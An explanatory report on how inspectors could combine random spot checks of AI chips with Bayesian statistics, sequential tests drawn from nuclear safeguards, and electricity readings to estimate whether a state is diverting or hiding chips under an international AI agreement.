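# Combining chip inspections with power, trade and intelligence evidence

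## What is being checked, and how evidence changes a probability

AI chips are the specialised processors that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence. They are expensive, the most advanced AI systems need thousands of them, and a handful of firms make nearly all of them. This makes them one of the few ingredients of AI that one government can hope to count on another's territory. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how many AI chips a state may hold or what it may do with them. Each party to such an agreement would want to know whether the others were complying. Inspectors could visit data centres and check some of the chips, and governments would also have electricity records, satellite images, trade figures and intelligence reports. They would need to combine all this into one estimate of how likely it is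 that a state is cheating, and to decide how far the other evidence can replace inspections, which are costly and intrusive.

### Declarations and spot checks

A declaration is a list of what a state has and where. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which each state reports the location of its data centres, counts the AI chips in them and keeps a registry up to date. Inspectors then visit the reported sites and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is there. The chips on the list, with their locations, make up the *declared stock*. Because chips differ in speed, proposals often count them in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

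*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a spot check works for chips that American firms have sold abroad. The company sends its inventory list, serial numbers and a map of the racks in advance. On site, inspectors take a random sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with the list and with the facility's own equipment database. If every chip in the sample is present and as declared, the result is a *clean sample*.

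Equipment that passes an inspection can still be fake. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs and to examine the stickers for tampering. A check of stickers alone has a lower *detection probability* (the chance that a given check reveals a violation of a given size if there is one) than its sample size suggests.

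States might accept all this because, without verification, they may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want. Harack, Trager and colleagues make this argument in *Verification for International AI Governance*, comparing the problem to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. They point to the last years of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic arms-control options and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Inspection also lets a state that is keeping its word show that it is. Scher and Thiergart define verification as whatever gives one party "greater confidence" that the other is following the rules. Because confidence comes in degrees, it can be expressed as a probability.

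### Who has proposed it, and what exists

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early catalogue of ten methods, grouped by how much cooperation each needs. A state can use satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without the suspect's consent. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need access. Automatic location tracking and reporting need rules about how manufacturers build the chips. The paper also describes ways to evade the methods that need no consent, such as putting a data centre inside a power plant to hide its electricity use, and proposes overlapping the methods so that one covers another's gaps.

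Scher and Thiergart focus mainly on chips and their supply chain. They expect less from searching for secret data centres, because these may be hard to find and newer training methods let scattered sites work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends random sampling to a chip's whole life, from manufacture to destruction. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

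*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed treaty design. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, most of which already combine inspections with other evidence. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring.

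No agreement of this kind is in force in December 2026. The closest existing practice is national. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, can inspect exported chips on site and requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Talks between Washington and Beijing have covered only related subjects. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, at a summit that, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), brought no major breakthroughs. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also warned at those talks that regulation could hamper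 innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Shih, Song and colleagues conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that practical and mutually acceptable arrangements still need research, testing and engagement with public authorities.

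### Two ways to cheat

A state that has signed a chip limit can break it through *diversion* or by keeping a *hidden stock*. Diversion means declaring chips honestly and later removing some of them in secret. A hidden stock is made up of chips that the state left off its initial list or acquired later without reporting them.

Koopmanschap and Barten similarly distinguish preventing violations at monitored facilities from tracking new chips and finding existing chips that nobody declared. The first problem is broader than diversion because it includes forbidden use of chips that never move. They argue that finding undeclared existing chips is the first of these problems to become intractable as the amount of computing power that matters shrinks.

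Inspecting a random sample of the declared stock can expose diversion, because a diverted chip is on the list but missing from its rack. Sampling will not reveal undeclared chips, however, because they are not on the list and the declared sites look the same whether or not a hidden stock exists. Even if inspectors checked every declared chip and found each one in its rack, they would learn nothing about undeclared chips.

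Such a stock could exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report these figures, think further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave something on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

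### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a clean sample, or any other evidence, should change the estimated probability of a violation. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a violation are its probability divided by the probability of compliance, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

Call the evidence E. The probability of a violation once E is known is

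P(violation | E) = P(E | violation) × P(violation) / P(E),

where the upright bar means "given". The formula for compliance has the same shape. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), the term that is hardest to estimate, and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The *prior* is the probability, or odds, of a violation before considering the evidence, and the *posterior* is the same quantity afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if there is a violation, divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of a violation, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

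This example uses invented numbers. An inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has removed chips from a warehouse, and compares the warehouse's shipping log with the declared list. If chips have been removed, the log would still match 30% of the time, because whoever took them may have falsified the paperwork. If none have been removed, it would match only 90% of the time, because clerks make mistakes. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, which lowers the odds of removal from 1:4 to 1:12 and the probability from 20% to about 8%. A mismatch has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.1, or 7, which raises the odds to 7:4 and the probability to about 64%.

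Now the inspector obtains footage from a camera at the gate, which shows nothing leaving. Suppose that it too has a ratio of one third. It is tempting to multiply again, for odds of 1 to 36 and a probability under 3%. That step is valid only if the log and the footage are *conditionally independent*: once we know whether there is a violation, one tells us nothing more about the other. In symbols,

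P(A and B | violation) = P(A | violation) × P(B | violation),

and the same must hold given compliance. The word "conditionally" matters. Two good sources will tend to agree simply because both respond to the same facts, and that agreement is harmless. The trouble starts when they share a source of error. If the second item were a customs form that the same clerk had copied from the log, it would match whenever the log matched, its ratio would be 1 once the log was known, and the probability would stay at 8%. Multiplying regardless would count one piece of evidence twice.

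### A state with a million declared chips

In this example, a state declares 1,000,000 chips, each worth one H100-equivalent, at ten sites with 100,000 each. Before any checks, the other parties put the probability of compliance at 90%. They see a 5% chance that the state has diverted 10,000 chips and a 5% chance that it has a hidden stock of 10,000 chips. For simplicity, they rule out both at once. They want evidence that lowers the total probability of a violation to 1% or less. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any real state, and finding a defensible prior is a separate, hard problem.

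Ten thousand chips are only 1% of this declared stock, but in about three days they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. This assumes the chips are H100s, which perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and that they run at 40% of that speed.

Suppose inspectors check all 1,000,000 chips with a method that never errs, and find every one.

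| Possibility | Prior (illustrative) | Chips at declared sites | Chips elsewhere | After a perfect, clean check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 90% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 94.7% |
| Diversion | 5% | 990,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Hidden stock | 5% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5.3% |

Once diversion is ruled out, the hidden stock becomes slightly more probable than before, because the probability assigned to diversion is redistributed proportionally among the remaining possibilities. The total probability of a violation falls from 10% to 5.3%, which is still more than five times the target, and no amount of sampling at the declared sites can lower it further.

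The example also shows why the two violations need separate entries in the calculation. Suppose, more realistically, that an inspection has a 90% chance of detecting the diversion and never gives a false alarm. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for diversion and 1 for the hidden stock. Someone who treated both as a single "violation" would average these to 0.55, raise that to the fifth power after five clean inspections, and get a probability of about 0.6%, well within the target. The true figure would still be 5.3%. The inspections may well be conditionally independent given diversion and given a hidden stock, but they are not independent given "a violation of some kind", because each clean result makes it more probable that any violation is a hidden stock, which inspections cannot detect.

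Let *a* be the combined likelihood ratio of all the evidence for diversion against compliance, and *b* the same ratio for a hidden stock against compliance. On the illustrative priors, the total probability of a violation meets the target of 1% or less when *a* + *b* is no more than about 0.18. If sampling reduced *a* to zero, the rest of the evidence would have to be at least 5.5 times as probable under compliance as under a hidden stock. If sampling left *a* at 0.1, it would have to be about 12 times as probable.

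## What clean inspections show, and how results add up over time

Random sampling can lower only the part of the total probability that comes from diversion. How far it lowers that part depends only on the chance that inspectors would draw a clean sample even though chips were missing.

### The chance of a clean sample

Suppose a state declares N chips, of which M are gone, and inspectors check n chips at random, never the same one twice. The first chip they pick is present with probability (N − M)/N. If it is, N − 1 chips remain on the list and N − M − 1 of those are present, so the second is present with probability (N − M − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that all n are present is the product

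P(clean) = (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. When the sample is a small part of the stock, crossing a few chips off the list hardly changes these fractions, and each is close to 1 − f, where f = M/N is the fraction missing. That gives the approximation

P(clean) ≈ (1 − f)ⁿ.

In the illustrative example, 10,000 of a million chips are missing, so f is 1%. With 299 checks, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 0.0495, so the detection probability is just over 95%. With 298 checks, it is just under 95%. The exact formula changes the result only in the fifth decimal place.

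The size of the stock hardly affects how many checks are needed. If 1% of 100 million chips were missing, 299 checks would still be enough. For a small stock, the exact formula gives a somewhat lower number. With 10 chips missing from 1,000, 258 checks are enough, because they cover about a quarter of the list. The number of checks needed depends mainly on the fraction missing, and it rises steeply as that fraction shrinks.

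| Chips missing from 1,000,000 | Clean checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 299 |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 17 | about 162,000 |

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 chips outside monitored sites. Sampling could find a diversion of 17 only by checking a sixth of all the chips the state owns. Parties to an agreement therefore have to decide how large a diversion must be to matter before they can work out how many checks they need. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies states' declarations of nuclear material, does the same. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency bases its sample sizes on the probability of finding at least one defective item when the defects together amount to a "significant quantity", which for plutonium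 is 8 kilograms. The agency uses an approximate formula, and they found that an exact calculation would reduce the sample by three items at most.

Inspectors also have to draw their sample from the whole list of chips. If they picked one of the ten sites at random and checked 299 chips there, a state that had taken all 10,000 chips from a single site would escape detection nine times in ten. Drawing the 299 chips from all ten sites together keeps the chance of detection at 95% wherever the chips were taken from, but inspectors would have to travel to all ten sites.

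If a check never raises a false alarm, a compliant state always produces a clean sample, so the likelihood ratio of a clean sample is (1 − f)ⁿ divided by 1, or simply (1 − f)ⁿ. A sample planned for 95% detection has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 if it comes back clean. In the example, 299 clean checks cut the probability of diversion from 5% to 0.26%. The total probability of a violation falls from 10% to 5.5%, close to the 5.3% that a perfect check of every chip would leave. Reducing it much further requires other kinds of evidence, which may also be able to replace some of these checks.

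### When a check can miss

All this assumes that an inspector whose sample includes a missing chip will notice it is gone, but a replica of the kind alleged in the Super Micro case might pass inspection. Scher and Thiergart rate checks for tampering as easy only if the chips were designed to show tampering.

Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues published *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* in 2022 in the bulletin of ESARDA, a European association for nuclear safeguards research. The paper separates the chance that the sample includes a defective item from the chance that the instrument recognises it. In its smallest example, eight of ten items are sound, one has a defect that the instrument always recognises, and one has a defect that it recognises half the time. Measuring one item at random gives a detection probability of 15% (1/10 × 1 + 1/10 × 0.5), and measuring two gives 29%.

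Let q be the chance that a check detects an absent or fake chip when it samples one. A single check exposes the diversion with probability qf, so the chance that all n checks come back clean is (1 − qf)ⁿ. If q is one half, 299 checks detect the illustrative diversion 78% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 598. If good replicas reduce q to one tenth, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks.

That formula assumes each fake passes or fails independently, so it may greatly overstate how strongly clean results count against diversion. Replicas from one workshop would probably all fool a given test or all fail it. Suppose there is an even chance that the state's replicas fool the inspectors' method completely. The chance of 299 clean results under diversion is then 0.5 × 0.0495 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.52, whereas the formula with q = 0.5 gives 0.22. More checks of the same kind can never bring the likelihood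 ratio below 0.5. Only a different kind of check, such as running a computation on the chip, can do that.

A state that knows which instruments inspectors use can also plan its removals to make detection less likely. Annadevula and colleagues rework a published case of a storage pond with 2,500 assemblies of spent nuclear fuel, each with 96 rods. Inspectors make 100 measurements: 10 with a device that detects only a completely emptied assembly, 65 with one that detects when 30% of the rods are gone, and 25 with one that detects almost any removal. The state wants 8 kilograms of plutonium, as much as four whole assemblies contain. Its best plan is to take 28 rods from each of about 14 assemblies, just under the 30% threshold. Only the 25 most sensitive measurements can then detect the removal, and the detection probability drops to 13%. The same problem arises with chips if inspectors read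 the serial number of every chip in a sample of 299 but switch on only 50. The detection probability is 95% if the missing chips leave empty slots, but 39% if convincing replicas take their place.

### How much is missing

A detection probability applies to a diversion of a particular size, and the example has so far allowed only one size, though a real cheat might take more or less. Nuclear accountants have long faced this problem with uranium and plutonium, which they must weigh and analyse because they cannot count them. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, describes the usual method. At the end of each period the accountants compute a material balance, which is opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. They raise an alarm if the balance exceeds two or three times its standard measurement error, and they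 treat a balance just under that threshold the same as a balance of zero. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a loss has to reach 3.3 times the measurement error before this test detects it 95% of the time.

Dixon (1982), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Evaluation of Nuclear Material Safeguards Activities*, proposed estimating a probability distribution for the amount of material missing instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Each test needs a "response function", which gives the relative probability of every possible result for each true amount missing. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each amount by the response function at that amount, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. Anything with a response function can be included, so Dixon could treat surveillance of a store and a material balance in one framework.

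For a clean sample, the response function is (1 − M/N)ⁿ as a function of M. Suppose the illustrative 5% prior for diversion covers three possible sizes.

| Possibility | Prior (illustrative) | Chance of 299 clean checks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 90% | 1 | 93.2% |
| 1,000 chips diverted | 2% | 0.74 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 chips diverted | 2% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 chips diverted | 1% | 0.0000002 | practically 0% |
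| Hidden stock | 5% | 1 | 5.2% |

The probability that some diversion has taken place falls by a factor of three, from 5% to about 1.6%, while the expected number of diverted chips falls by a factor of nearly thirty, from 720 to about 26. A government worried about large secret training runs would care more about the drop in expected chips.

The method's weakness is that the prior must now also assign probabilities to different sizes of diversion. If the whole 5% had been assigned to a diversion of 1,000 chips, the same clean sample would have left the probability of diversion at 3.8%. If a report gives the likelihood ratio for each size, readers can combine those ratios with their own priors.

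### Stopping when the evidence suffices

So far, a single mismatch has counted as proof of a violation. In practice, inspectors would find some innocent mismatches, such as when a technician replaces a failed chip and forgets to update the log. They would then need a rule for how many mismatches are too many. One option is to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose innocent mismatches turn up in 0.1% of checks, and mismatches of all kinds turn up in 1% of checks when chips are being diverted. Inspectors could then check 628 chips and suspect diversion if they found three or more mismatches. The chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing diversion would each be at most 5%.

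Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out how to decide after each check whether to stop. Dodge and Romig had devised precursors for factory inspection in 1929, in which inspectors took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*. Wald's test, the sequential probability ratio test, works as follows with the illustrative rates.

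1. Choose the acceptable errors. Let α be the chance of accusing a compliant state and β the chance of clearing one that has diverted chips. Here both are 5%.
2. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. After each clean check, multiply the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. After each discrepancy, multiply it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.
4. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19, stop and conclude that there is diversion. If it falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19, stop and accept compliance. Otherwise check another chip.

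If every check is clean, the ratio falls to 1/19 after 326 checks and the test accepts compliance, which here means ruling out a diversion of about this size. One discrepancy multiplies the ratio by 10 and takes about 254 more clean checks to offset, so a state with one innocent discrepancy needs 580 clean checks in all. Two discrepancies among the first 185 checks push the ratio past 19 and end the test in favor of diversion. At any point, the ratio is an ordinary likelihood ratio, so anyone can multiply their own prior odds by it.

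A compliant state passes with 326 clean checks in a row about 72% of the time. Including the cases that take longer, the test averages a little over 400 checks when the state is compliant and about 250 when it has diverted chips, compared with 628 for the fixed plan. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same error rates. Because this result only concerns averages, an unlucky compliant state could still face a much longer inspection than under the fixed plan. An agreement that lets inspectors stop early must therefore also let them continue past 628 checks when the results are still inconclusive.

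### When diversion can start at any time

Wald's test has a beginning and an end, but a chip agreement would run for years, and a state could start cheating at any time. If inspectors kept multiplying the ratio by each new result, a long honest record could hide later cheating. After 1,000 clean checks, the ratio would be about 0.0001. If diversion began the next day, it would take six discrepancies in quick succession to raise the ratio above 19.

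Page's test, which dates from 1954, removes that credit. In the chip example, inspectors would keep the same running ratio but never let it fall below 1. Two discrepancies with no more than 183 clean checks between them would then reach 19, however long the clean record before them. For nuclear balances, the overview by Burr and colleagues gives the rule as

Pᵢ = max(0, Pᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ/σᵢ − k), with an alarm when Pᵢ exceeds h.

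Here xᵢ is the material balance in period i, σᵢ is its measurement error, and P is the cumulative sum. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary error. The best k for detecting a steady loss is half the size of that loss, measured in units of σ. Taking the maximum with zero is equivalent to starting a new Wald test whenever the previous one ends in favour of compliance.

Without a lower limit, the test never ends, so false alarms accumulate. With an alarm threshold of 19 and 1,000 checks a year, a fully compliant state in the chip example would trigger a false alarm in about one year in eight. Raising the threshold so that an alarm requires three discrepancies close together reduces this to less than one year in twenty but slows detection. Nuclear analysts usually use simulation to choose the threshold, h, so that the yearly false-alarm rate is 5%.

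Nuclear accounting has long used tests like these to detect losses. Markin and Shipley's *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (1982) compared Wald's test, Page's test and a modified Page's test by how soon each would reveal a loss and how likely each was to catch an abrupt one. A setting with a large k and a small h suits a sudden theft, and one with a small k and a large h suits a slow leak, so Burr and colleagues suggest running both at once. The computer program Beedgen describes in *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* applies three tests to the same series of balances.

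Whether more frequent testing helps depends on how quickly material is taken. If nuclear material disappears over a single day, frequent balances give a much higher detection probability than an annual one. If the same amount is taken gradually over a year, one test at the end of the year does slightly better than many small ones. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) notes that plants tend to make their formal decision once a year, when they shut down and clean out, and that detection probabilities fall when a diversion spans several periods. It recommends combining scheduled tests with tests that follow the data as they arrive.

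Chips are easier in this respect because a chip that left its rack two years ago is still missing today, whereas a material balance measures only what went missing during one period. If a state took 5,000 chips in each of two years, 299 checks at the end of the first year would have a 78% chance of exposing it, and another 299 at the end of the second year could detect any of the 10,000 missing chips. The state would have about a 1% chance of passing both rounds undetected.

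A leak at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England shows why someone has to add up small signs. The US Department of Energy described it in *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). In the summer of 2004, a comparison of shipments and receipts fell slightly outside its tolerance, but the accounting staff were not concerned. Samples from the floor of a sealed cell tested positive for uranium in November and again in February, and investigators found no sign that anyone had acted on the results. Operators looked into two of the more than 100 spurious alarms from a level indicator. When a large discrepancy appeared in March 2005, staff blamed an arithmetic error. In April, a recalculation confirmed that 19 tons of uranium had left the system, and a camera found 83,000 litres of solution in the cell.

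Nobody had stolen anything, and the material never left the building. Still, over nine months the staff saw several weak signs of a leak and dismissed each one separately. Their prior for a leak in such a new plant was so close to zero that no likelihood ratio they were likely to meet could move it. A cumulative test would at least have added the balance discrepancies into one running total.

### Looking as often as one likes

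The error rate of an ordinary statistical test holds for a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Governments watching a chip agreement would look whenever a new result came in, and would be tempted to stop when the results suited them. If inspectors ran a separate test each year with a 5% false-alarm rate, a compliant state would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

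Statisticians have recently developed "anytime-valid" tests, whose error guarantee holds however often someone checks the data and whenever they stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, calls the underlying theory the most technically novel development of the period. The theory centers on the *e-value*, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines as a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1.

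The running ratio in the chip example qualifies because, under compliance, the average multiplier per check is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1. The review explains the idea through gambling. An inspector starts with one dollar and bets on diversion at odds that are fair if the state is honest. Each discrepancy multiplies the stake by ten, and each clean check reduces it by a little under 1%. If the state is honest, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, even if the betting goes on for decades.

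*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that, for likelihood ratios like this one, the new theory gives Wald's 1945 test without its lower limit. Inspectors using it can declare a violation at any time but can never formally accept compliance. Treaty members also want reassurance, which they can get by testing the hypothesis that a state has diverted chips. The inverse of the ratio is then an e-value, and it reaches 20 after 332 clean checks. A state that had diverted 1% of its chips before the checks began would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that value. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies methods of this family to auditing, where the list is finite and the auditor does not check the same item twice, as with a declared stock of chips.

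These guarantees hold only if the assumed rates are right. If poor record-keeping by the state causes innocent mismatches in 0.3% of checks, the average multiplier under compliance rises above 1, to about 1.02 per check, and the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds. Inspectors would have to estimate the rate of innocent mismatches from facilities they already trust, or assume a cautiously high rate, which would make each discrepancy weaker evidence of a violation.

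### How old results lose value

A sample shows what was in the racks on the day of the inspection. Afterwards the state may change its mind, and the probability of diversion creeps up again. If that probability is p today and a compliant state has a chance h of starting to divert chips during the coming year, then a year later it is

p + (1 − p) × h.

As an illustration, suppose there is a 1% probability (p) that a state has already diverted chips, and a 3% chance (h) that it starts within a year if it hasn't. A state that diverts is assumed to take 10,000 chips and keep them, and the calculation leaves out the hidden stock. After a year without inspection, the probability of diversion is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 4%. To bring it back to 1%, inspectors need a likelihood ratio of about 0.24, which takes 141 clean checks, ignoring innocent mismatches.

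The timing of checks matters as well as their total number. With 141 checks every year, the probability of an undetected diversion swings between 1% and 4%. With 57 checks every quarter, or 228 a year, it never rises above 1.8%. If inspectors stayed away for five years, it would climb to 15%, and a single round of 285 clean checks would bring it back to 1%. That is far fewer checks than five annual rounds would take, but the other parties would have faced a growing risk in the meantime, and a state that had diverted chips would have had years to use them.

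A clean inspection becomes weaker evidence about the present as it ages, because it could not have detected diversion that began later. Suppose the probability of diversion was 5% when inspectors drew 299 chips and found them all clean. At the time, that result had a likelihood ratio of 0.05. As evidence about whether the state is diverting chips now, its likelihood ratio weakens to 0.39 after one year, equivalent to about 93 fresh clean checks, and to 0.74 after five years, equivalent to about 30. How fast the evidence weakens depends on h, the rate at which new diversion begins. Nobody can measure h directly, but it would rise in a crisis or a technological race, and it may fall if the state expects to be caught.

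This limits when results from different rounds may be multiplied. Suppose two rounds of 299 checks, a year apart, both come back clean. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.0025, which would lower a 5% probability of diversion to 0.013%. That figure is right for a diversion already in place at the first round. To cover later diversions, inspectors must update after the first round, add the 3% risk of a new diversion during the year, and then update again after the second round. The result is 0.17%, about thirteen times as high.

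Inspectors must also draw a fresh sample from the whole list for each round, after the state's last chance to move chips. If they skipped the chips they had checked the year before, the state would know which ones were safe to take. Inspectors may use earlier results to decide whether to hold another round, because a product of e-values remains valid if each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. However, they must include every round they hold in the product, even those that went badly.

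A repeat round also misses whatever the first round's method could not detect. In the earlier example, replicas have an even chance of fooling the inspectors' method completely, and one clean round of 299 checks has a likelihood ratio of 0.52. If two clean rounds in quick succession were conditionally independent, their combined ratio would be 0.52 squared, or about 0.28. But replicas that fool the method in March will fool it again in April, so the combined ratio is actually 0.50.

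## Electricity use and satellite images as evidence of chip numbers

A power meter can expose the diversion of chips that have been replaced with non-working replicas, because the replicas draw no electricity. A check of serial numbers would miss the swap if the replicas carried convincing ones. A meter also covers every chip at a site at once. But agreements are written in numbers of chips, so readings in megawatts have to be converted into a chip count, and each step of the conversion adds error.

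### From megawatts to chips

H100 chips usually come eight to a server, together with ordinary processors, memory and fans. Nvidia rates such a server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), more than it draws in practice. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured a peak of 8.4 kW during training, even with the chips almost fully busy. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) added published data from larger clusters and found that demanding training runs drew, on average, no more than 76% of the rated power.

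Servers account for only part of a data centre's power use. In its *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres from public evidence, Epoch AI adds 14% to the servers' power for other computing equipment. It then adds 20% for cooling and electrical losses at sites run by the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 40% elsewhere.

| Step | Calculation | Power per H100 |
|---|---|---|
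| Share of the server's rating | 10.2 kW / 8 | 1.28 kW |
| Actual draw in heavy training | × 0.76 | 0.97 kW |
| Other computing equipment | × 1.14 | 1.10 kW |
| Cooling and electrical losses | × 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.33 to 1.55 kW |

On these figures, 10,000 busy H100s draw 13 to 15 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about what the servers alone would draw.

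Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the figure also depends on the generation of chip. Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres lists their "IT power", the power that reaches the computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power, or 0.85 kW each. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses 1.27 kW per H100-equivalent. At these rates, 100 MW of IT power could supply anywhere from about 79,000 to 118,000 H100-equivalents. The gap may widen as companies install new chips in old buildings. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, which would cut the power per H100-equivalent from 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. Inspectors therefore need to know which chip models a site contains, and they can confirm this when they check their sample.

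Electricity use also depends on how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 100,000 chips that are busy 70% of the time uses about as much electricity as one with 90,000 chips that are busy 78% of the time. The type of work also affects power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which power peaked about 3% below the maximum when the chips were training models, and about 21% below it when they were running finished ones.

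A monthly electricity bill is weak evidence unless the operator also shows what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes putting sensors such as power meters inside declared data centres, so that inspectors could check whether the declared computing jobs account for all the computing done there. The paper lists predicting a job's power use as an open research problem.

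### The likelihood ratio of a matching reading

In the illustrative example, each of the ten declared sites has 100,000 chips. At 1 kW per chip, a site should draw 100 MW. If 10,000 chips are missing from one site, that site should draw 90 MW.

Let L be the load that the declaration implies, d the power that the missing chips would have drawn, and x the reading. The reading will rarely equal the expected load exactly, because the conversion from chips to megawatts is uncertain. Suppose the error follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation s. The probability of a reading x is then proportional to

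exp(−(x − L)² / 2s²) if the state is complying, and

exp(−(x − L + d)² / 2s²) if the chips are gone.

Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio,

exp(−(d² + 2d(x − L)) / 2s²).

When the reading matches the declaration, x equals L and the ratio is exp(−d² / 2s²). The ratio depends on the missing power, d, relative to the error, s. Because the formula squares both, doubling the missing power far more than doubles the strength of the evidence.

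The table shows the ratio for a matching reading at one 100 MW site. The 5 MW error is illustrative. The 14 MW error is based on the measured accuracy of a model by Newkirk and colleagues that predicts a server's power use from the work it is doing. The model's predictions were off by 11.4% on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 14% if the errors are normally distributed.

| Chips missing from the site | Missing power | Ratio if s = 5 MW | Ratio if s = 14 MW |
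|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 20,000 | 20 MW | 0.0003 | 0.36 |

With the smaller error, a matching reading is strong evidence that nobody has taken 20,000 chips from the site, but almost no evidence about whether anyone has taken 1,000. With the larger error, it is weak evidence even about the removal of 10,000. The true error for a whole site could be smaller than 14%, because some errors cancel out over thousands of servers, but a wrong assumption about what all the servers were running would not cancel out. Inspectors would do much worse if they ignored the workload and relied on the manufacturer's rating, a method for which Newkirk and colleagues found errors of 27–37%.

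More efficient chips weaken the evidence further. Epoch AI projects 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent for Omaha, so 10,000 missing H100-equivalents would leave a gap of only 4.4 MW. Even with an error of 5 MW, the likelihood ratio for a matching reading would rise from 0.14 to 0.68.

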